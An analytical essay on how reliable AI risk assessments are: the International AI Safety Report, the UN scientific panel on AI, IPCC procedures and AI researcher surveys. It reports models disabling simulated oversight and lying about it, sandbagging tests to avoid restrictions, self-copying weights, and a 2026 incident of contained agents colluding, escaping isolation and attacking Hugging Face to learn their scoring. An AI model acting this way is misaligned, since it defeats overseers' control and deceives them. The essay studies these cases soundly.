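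Seoighe also asked for future reports to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the regulations that could reduce those effects. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. He may have been speaking for others too, since Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025) reports that he saw his role as connecting Ireland's AI experts with the project.

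No panel member recorded the opposite complaint, that the interim report understated the danger. This is not strong evidence that the report's balance was right, because governments chose the panel members and recording a dissent was optional. The 2026 edition's table of contents has no "Differing views" section, perhaps because nobody on the panel still disagreed or because members no longer had the option to record a dissent.

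Later editions met only part of Seoighe's request. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate subjects in 2026 to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable AI, because uncertainty is greatest there. They left broader concerns, including human rights and fairness, to other assessments such as the UN Panel's. The interim report had 13 sections on individual risks and the 2026 edition has eight, so loss of control is now a larger share of the list.

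An assistant has to allow for this change when a user asks which AI risks are most important. The lack of a section on privacy, for example, doesn't mean that the International AI Safety Report treats privacy as a minor problem. The report also doesn't rank the eight remaining risks by probability or expected harm.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, criticises debates about AI for giving too much attention to extreme positions on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence. It doesn't single out the Report, but the Report's narrower scope makes the criticism more relevant. One answer is that the 2026 edition is still largely about existing problems, such as fraud, cyberattacks, unreliable software and emotional dependence on chatbots. Another is that a scientific review can be most useful where evidence is limited, provided the writers make clear how limited it is.

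### The loss of American support

The United States belonged to the Expert Advisory Panel for the first full edition. In July 2025 the UK government still listed an American member, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition has no American nominee, which is why the number of countries fell from 30 to 29. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

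The reason is unclear. American officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Department of Commerce didn't respond to a request for comment.

The United States' decision not to endorse the 2026 edition has little effect on the scientific quality of the Report. Its findings don't require government approval, many of the writers work at American universities, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. The decision matters more for the Report's standing as a neutral source. An American user who distrusts international bodies may give it less weight without their government's support, and an assistant shouldn't tell that user that the United States endorsed this edition.

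### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", and they give no probability. Some experts think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible. An assistant that defers to the Report on this question can therefore describe the disagreement but has no probability to cite.

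The definition is narrower than many users might expect. It excludes "passive loss of control", in which people gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they have little real influence. It also excludes current systems that merely behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

According to the writers, experts disagree about the likelihood because they disagree about three things: how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and how people will deploy it. All three conditions have to hold for this kind of loss of control to occur, so its probability is a product:

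P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(harmful propensity, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both).

The Report gives no numbers for these factors, but invented ones show how the disagreement can grow. If one expert puts capability at 80%, propensity at 50% and opportunity at 50%, these multiply to 20%. If another puts them at 40%, 10% and 25%, they multiply to 1%. The experts differ by factors of two, five and two, so their totals differ by a factor of 20. It would be more informative for an assistant to ask which of the three conditions the user doubts than to quote either total.

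The evidence on capability comes mainly from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result in a safety test is less reassuring than before.

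These experiments are limited because researchers often create the conditions that produce the behaviour. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems don't show such capabilities consistently in ordinary use, and that when they do behave this way, they usually fail in basic ways or are detected. In one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers, but models couldn't reliably complete other steps needed to replicate themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

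A harmful propensity could come from a person who deliberately instructs an AI system to escape control. Researchers worry more often about misalignment, in which a system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. One cause is training that teaches a system an unintended goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The experiment shows how this can happen, but it provides little evidence about how often it will happen in much more capable systems or how dangerous the goals will be.

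Deployment determines what a capable and misaligned system could do. A customer service chatbot has fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent that can run code and create new cloud computing resources. The International AI Safety Report points out that competition may push companies to grant such access early and to spend less on safeguards. This part of the risk depends on decisions that people have yet to make, so better experiments on AI models can't settle it.

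The International AI Safety Report concludes that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control in the future. The interim report had also found no consensus, so 21 months of further research and review did not resolve the main disagreement. An assistant can defer to the Report with some confidence on why experts disagree, but the Report gives it no basis for saying that loss of control is likely or unlikely.

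### Firmer findings on cyberattacks and biological risk

The International AI Safety Report states that criminals and attackers associated with governments are already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An assistant can adopt the finding that attackers use AI without relying on any theory about future systems, because the finding describes events that have already occurred.

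Even here, the International AI Safety Report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, since defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses. Some of the evidence on real attacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. These companies can see how customers misuse their models, but not what attackers do with other models, and they choose which cases to publish.

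The findings on biological risk are firm about what models can do but less certain about the resulting danger. AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards show that the developers took this possibility seriously, but the tests didn't demonstrate that a novice could succeed.

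A novice would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still difficult to assess how far material barriers prevent people from obtaining such weapons. An assistant that told a user "experts have found that AI lets anyone make a biological weapon" would therefore misreport them. It could instead say that models now provide knowledge that used to require an expert, and that the effect on the chance of an attack is uncertain.

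The strength of the evidence varies within each risk as well as between risks. The evidence on cyberattacks includes observed misuse, the evidence on biological weapons consists mainly of tests of models' knowledge, and the evidence on loss of control combines behaviour observed in the laboratory with theory about systems that don't yet exist. An assistant that described all three simply as "findings of the *International AI Safety Report*" would hide these differences.

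### How the Report has aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, because they failed on long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

They also gave readers a way to estimate how quickly their half-hour figure for programming tasks would become outdated. The length of the tasks that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, half an hour at the end of 2025 would become

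30 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 98 minutes

a year later. The half-hour figure would then be too low by a factor of more than three before the next annual edition appeared.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These results are not directly comparable with the Report's half-hour figure, which concerns programming tasks that agents complete reliably, because OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time. Still, they show that agents now often succeed at tasks several times longer than the Report's example.

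Events in July were a harder test of the Report's description of agents' behaviour. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had accessed the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to do this mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation they were in.

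The February edition gives readers little reason to expect cooperation on this scale. Its task-length figures describe what one agent can complete, but many agents working together may achieve things that none could alone. Its statement that models usually fail or get caught when they undermine oversight came mostly from experiments in which researchers set up the conditions. At OpenAI, the agents cooperated without permission during an evaluation meant to test their cybersecurity skills.

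Other parts of the Report have held up better. The Report warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in evaluations, which fits the motive that METR describes. Its definition of loss of control is also still useful for judging the incident. The attack was a serious failure of containment, but it doesn't appear to meet that definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

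An assistant can therefore keep using the Report's definitions and its explanation of why experts disagree, but it should check every statement about what "current" systems can do against newer evidence. If a user asks in December 2026 whether AI agents can escape control, the assistant should say that the Report concluded in February that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities, and it should also mention the July attack.

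## The IPCC and the United Nations panel on AI

People who want an authoritative source on AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the model. Its member governments can block a sentence in its main summaries, a power that the governments supporting the *International AI Safety Report* don't have over that report. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI that resembles the IPCC in some ways. How far an assistant should defer to the new panel depends partly on which of the IPCC's strengths it shares.

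### How the IPCC produces a report

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments choose the subjects of its reports, approve the outlines and elect the scientists who oversee the work. Volunteer authors assess published research, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate these authors, and the elected scientists choose among the nominees.

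Outside experts then review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final draft of the summary. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. The authors must answer comments in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors addressed 78,007 comments. A reader who suspects that an oil-producing country had a finding softened in review can look up what it asked for and how the authors replied. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* can't look up an AI company's comments and the replies to them.

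Finally, government delegates and authors meet for a week or two to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Changes need consensus, and the authors check that each one is consistent with the chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating their wording, so an assistant that needs the scientists' own words should look there.

Approval by governments can make a finding more persuasive, especially when those governments would rather object. In 2021 Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters accepted an IPCC summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal". To use invented numbers, suppose a reluctant government would accept a well-supported sentence with probability 0.5 and a poorly supported one with probability 0.1, while a sympathetic government would accept them with probabilities 0.95 and 0.8. Acceptance by the reluctant government then multiplies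 by 5 the odds that the sentence is well supported, while acceptance by the sympathetic one multiplies them by only about 1.2.

Approving a summary doesn't commit a government to much, however. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

### The likelihood scale

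IPCC guidance from 2010 gives authors a fixed set of terms for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

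The probability ranges overlap, so a "very likely" outcome is also "likely". If the authors judge well, about two-thirds or more of the outcomes they call "likely" will happen. Critics can check their record against this. Many readers, however, understand the words differently.

IPCC authors use a separate scale, from very low to very high, to rate their confidence in a finding, based on how strong the evidence is and how well its sources agree. When the evidence is too weak for a probability, they can describe a danger without giving one. In the 2021 report, they wrote that they could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. They marked this as low confidence because scientists understand the relevant behaviour of ice sheets so poorly. An IPCC for AI would probably treat loss of control in the same way, describing the danger without giving an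 official probability of catastrophe.

Fixed likelihood terms also make it easier to see that a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If assessors called each of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all three could still be as low as 0.66³ ≈ 29%, which the IPCC would call unlikely.

### Errors, pressure and delay

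The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The Council concluded in 2010 that the process was successful overall but needed reform. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, and the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. Critics could show this because the IPCC keeps a record of review comments.

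The Council also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence. It recommended that authors give probabilities only where the evidence was sufficient, that review editors have more power to make authors respond to reviewers' comments, and that the IPCC adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC adopted one in 2011, 23 years after it was founded.

A more common charge is that governments weaken the findings. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report on reducing emissions, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on international cooperation. They removed whatever made even one government uncomfortable. Governments also cut figures that showed emissions by countries' income group. The full report kept the material, so the cuts mainly misled people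 who read only the summary.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to understate danger even without political pressure, because their profession values restraint and punishes false alarms more than missed dangers. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century but left out rapid changes in ice flow, which its scientists felt unable to quantify. The glacier error, however, exaggerated a danger, so readers can't correct for caution simply by raising every IPCC estimate.

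The IPCC's procedure is also slow. A full cycle takes six to seven years, and approval is becoming harder as climate change becomes more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by someone who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries. That pace would be a serious problem for reports on AI. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double 12 times during a seven-year cycle, a 4,096-fold increase.

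### How the United Nations set up its panel

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) (Minkara, 2026). The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms as individuals and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular topics. Their mandate excludes military AI.

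The Secretary-General recommended the Panel's members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. Governments therefore have a say in who sits on the Panel, but they have no say in what it writes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted the Panel to have a closer link with governments, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

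The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointments in February 2026 went to one. They passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members took no part. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

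The American delegate objected to the UN's role. The Panel hadn't yet produced any scientific findings to dispute. Two of its 40 members are American. An assistant can tell a user that the US government opposes the Panel without suggesting that American scientists reject its work.

Institutions in the United States produced 59 of 107 notable AI models in 2025, and those in China another 35, according to the Panel's own figures, but the limit of two members per country gives each country only 5% of the seats. A panel chosen this way probably knows more about health care in Rwanda or machine translation into Tigrinya, and less about training practices at OpenAI, than one chosen only for expertise in advanced models. Still, four members held primary positions at large American technology companies in June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which doubts whether the Panel can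 be fully independent of the industry. The Panel therefore has more direct industry participation than the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*.

### What the preliminary report concludes about severe risks

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members had first met in March. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it held a three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online, and it presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The text shows some signs of haste. For example, the summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the main text compares them with those of 1940.

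The Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its two main reasons are that AI could help people with little training carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. According to the Panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating. It expects the risk of losing control to grow "significantly" as systems get more freedom to act. It also warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable authoritarian rule.

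The Panel gives no probability for any of these outcomes and doesn't discuss human extinction. It has no fixed scale of likelihood terms, so a reader can't tell whether "may" means 1% or 50%. It does list examples of areas where it considers the evidence especially weak. These include biological and chemical weapons, where it finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but that the actual extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Loss of control isn't on the list, so a reader could infer that the evidence on it is firmer than the evidence on weapons, although the Panel doesn't claim this.

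The Panel does report numerical forecasts for the economy. It cites a survey in which the median economist expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, and adds that the experts disagreed mostly about how the economy would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. The Panel could have reported experts' estimates of catastrophe in the same way, with their spread and their weaknesses. Its mandate to synthesise existing research would have allowed this, since such surveys exist.

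The Panel gives less support for its findings on loss of control than an IPCC author would need to give. Its main paragraph on them cites no study. It later says that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped, but cites a theoretical paper from 2015, which can't show what methods existed in 2026. The claims may well be right, but when a user asks for the reasons, an assistant should cite the longer discussion by Bengio and colleagues, which covers much of the relevant evidence.

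An assistant also shouldn't count the Panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report* as independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites that report on several points, including the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. The Panel's agreement still has some value because its 39 other members add their own judgment.

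The report has a disclaimer like that of the *International AI Safety Report*. The text represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and it isn't the view of the United Nations. An assistant would therefore be wrong to write "the UN says AI may lead to catastrophe", but it can accurately attribute the claim to "a panel of experts appointed by the UN General Assembly". An assistant also has to separate the report from what people said when they presented it. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, spoke of risks "to our species", which goes beyond the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the Panel an "authoritative reference point" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He also told governments not to wait for more evidence, which is political advice that the Panel's mandate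 doesn't allow it to give.

### Briefs and criticism since July

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These factors closely match the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues had set out in February. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

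The Panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is much broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which the attack doesn't appear to meet. Whether the attack meets the Panel's definition depends on what "reliably" means, because people did stop the agents, but only after the agents had broken into another company's systems. Whether loss of control has already happened could therefore depend on the definition, so an assistant answering that question has to say which one it is using.

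Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated the attack mainly as a failure of the model and neglected the company's responsibility. They have a point about emphasis, since the press release names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson but describes agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern. Both explanations can be true, because a company can be at fault for running a misaligned agent in a badly secured environment. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Neither criticism shows that a factual finding is wrong, but both are useful to an assistant, because a user who hears only that "AI agents attacked a company" may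 not think to ask who was responsible for them.

Critics have also questioned the Panel's independence and openness. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues complain of "structural opacity". The United Kingdom had anticipated this problem in February, when it urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Resolution 79/325 has no such rules because governments couldn't agree on them. The Council adds that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel also issued the September brief as an "advance unedited version". An assistant should give the brief less weight than it would give a finished assessment.

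A further brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, followed in November, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Panel has to present its annual report at the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the date as 3–4 May 2027. In September 2027 the General Assembly will review the agreement that led to the Panel, and it may then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. An assistant that treats the Panel as permanent would be assuming the result of that review.

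### Whether AI has a body comparable to the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on climate change, its effects and possible responses | Evidence on general-purpose AI, with a focus on emerging risks since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who appoints | Governments elect a bureau, which selects authors from nominees | The UK chose the Chair, who chooses the writers; countries nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
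| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the main summaries | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| How it states uncertainty | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | In prose, with an account of experts' disagreements | In prose, with a list of evidence gaps |
| How often it reports | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
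| Which states object | The US president ordered withdrawal in January 2026; oil exporters have contested findings | The United States declined to back the 2026 edition | The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments; Ukraine objects to one member |

AI now has a standing scientific assessment body within the United Nations. The UN Panel has a global mandate, a regular reporting duty and members from every region, so the common claim that AI has no body comparable to the IPCC is less accurate than it was before August 2025. Unlike the IPCC, the Panel has no government approval of its text, no fixed terms for uncertainty and no long record of published reviews and replies. The *International AI Safety Report* has a more developed review process than the Panel's first report did, but a weaker claim to represent the world's governments, so neither matches the IPCC in both scientific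 procedure and political standing.

An assistant doesn't need all of these features. Government approval matters most to diplomats, who want a text that other countries have already accepted. A user who asks how dangerous AI is will benefit more from published review comments, which help people find errors, and fixed likelihood terms, which help them understand the answer. The UN Panel could adopt both without giving governments a vote on its text.

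The United States now opposes the IPCC as well as both AI bodies, so American opposition doesn't distinguish them either. If a government's objection were enough to disqualify a source, an assistant would also have to stop relying on the IPCC about the causes of global warming.

### Political standing and mature evidence

The IPCC had political standing before it had strong evidence on its central question. In 1990 it thought scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations for at least a decade. In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Governments were members and approved the summaries throughout, and the IPCC's confidence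 grew because the data and models improved.

Those data include estimates of global temperature from 1850 onwards and direct measurements of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Fourteen were consistent with the observed warming after adjustment for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Even so, some questions took decades. A 1979 assessment estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021.

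AI researchers have no comparable evidence about loss of control. Their data on how long AI agents can work begin only in 2019. Their tests stop measuring progress once every model scores close to 100%, and the Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem climate scientists don't have when they measure temperature. No established theory predicts the goals of a more capable system the way physics predicts how much heat a gas absorbs.

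An assistant can therefore give the IPCC's conclusion that people are warming the planet as its own answer. It has no similar basis for adopting the Panel's expectation that the risk of losing control of AI will grow significantly, and should report it as the judgment of 40 experts. That would still be true even if governments approved the Panel's next report line by line. The Panel notes that governments mainly see the test results developers choose to share, so outside access to advanced models and compulsory incident reporting would improve the evidence more than line-by-line approval would.

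## Large surveys of AI researchers

Neither the *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN Panel gives a probability of catastrophe, so an assistant that cites one will probably use 5%, the median in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. How far an assistant can rely on the 5% depends on who answered, what they were asked, and whether the many researchers who didn't reply think differently from those who did.

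### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who published in 2022 at one or more of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Each person received a private link so that enthusiasts couldn't share the survey with others.

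The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which made it harder for researchers to opt in because they were worried about risk. However, the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who followed the links could work out that the survey would ask about risk.

Grace and colleagues first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied much more often, so the researchers offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. An older analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% is normal for invitation lists of this size, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased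 sample.

The survey software showed most questions to random subsets of respondents, so no one saw every question. One question about extinction has only 655 answers because most of the other 2,000 respondents received a different version, not because they refused to answer.

### What the researchers answered

Every respondent received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would one day exist, respondents had to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

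Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ...". In the second, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, with "within the next 100 years" added.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
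|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second extinction question received a higher median than the first, although it asked only about extinction through loss of control, which can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine. Wording had a much larger effect on the same respondents' dates for AI milestones, but an assistant could still double the headline figure just by choosing the second question.

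Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction.

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. But 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The replies can therefore be accurately summarized as either "most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well" or "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster", but a user who hears only one of these summaries will misjudge the field.

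People rarely quote the answers to another question, which asked why others worry. Of the 671 respondents who received it, 11% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were "almost entirely" due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 44% thought this was true "to a large extent". Only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers may think the general public misunderstands AI. But the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, and some respondents may have been thinking of robot uprisings in films. The combined 55% is also compatible with the median of 5%, just as a doctor can believe that most fears about a drug are mistaken and still put the chance of a fatal side effect at 5%.

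Respondents agreed more about familiar dangers. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. These answers don't show whether respondents considered a scenario likely, very harmful or both.

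### How much non-response could matter

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached didn't reply, and nobody knows what they would have answered. If worried researchers replied more readily than others, the published figures exaggerate the field's concern. One can calculate how strong this tendency would have to be to shift the figures by a given amount.

In the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%. I will call them the worried group, although many of them were optimists overall. Let *s* be their share of the respondents and *r* the number of times more likely they were to reply than everyone else. Their share of all the researchers invited is then

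*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

If researchers who answered 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 0.58 / (0.58 + 2 × 0.42), or about 41%. Their share would be half if they were 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, times as likely to reply. At any higher ratio, the true median would be below 5%.

| Ratio *r* | True share of worried researchers | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others |
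|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 14% | 17% |
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 3 | 32% | 28% | 9% |

A ratio of 1.38 between the response rates requires only that about 17% of worried researchers replied and about 13% of the others did. The organisers could not detect such a small gap. An assistant can therefore safely say that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but it should be careful about claiming this of "most AI researchers".

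Non-response could have made a large minority look like a majority, but it could hardly have done the same for a fringe opinion. For the worried group to be only 10% of the field, its members would have to be about 12 times as likely to reply as everyone else, with 87% of them answering and only 7% of the rest.

The mean would also fall less than one might expect. Suppose the respondents outside the worried group gave extremely bad outcomes a 1% chance on average. The worried group must have averaged about 15% to produce the overall mean of 9%. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true mean would be between 6% and 7%.

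Non-response could also have biased the result in the other direction, as the first row of the table illustrates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. They might expect AI to become powerful sooner, but it isn't obvious whether they would also consider it more dangerous.

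### AI Impacts' replies to the problem

AI Impacts argues that large bias is unlikely, partly because few people dropped out. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. This is a good response to critics who suspect that sceptics quit partway through.

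Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions. If all of them had given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. This assumption is extreme. These people could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to extinction risk. But most non-respondents never opened the survey, and the dropout figures provide no information about them.

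AI Impacts' best argument is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it a lot, the median was 9%. Someone for whom the subject has only "come up in conversation a few times" is unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, so committed campaigners can't be the reason the overall median is as high as 5%.

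This argument compares respondents only with each other. A researcher who has never worried about AI but answers the survey may still be more willing to speculate about the far future than a colleague who ignores it. And if the 5% comes equally from people who have barely considered the question, as the argument implies, it is better evidence of what AI researchers will say when asked than of how dangerous AI is.

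According to a table in Grace and colleagues' appendix, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. This figure is hard to believe, and an assistant shouldn't repeat it, because another table gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among respondents who had thought more, which means at least half of them answered 5% or less.

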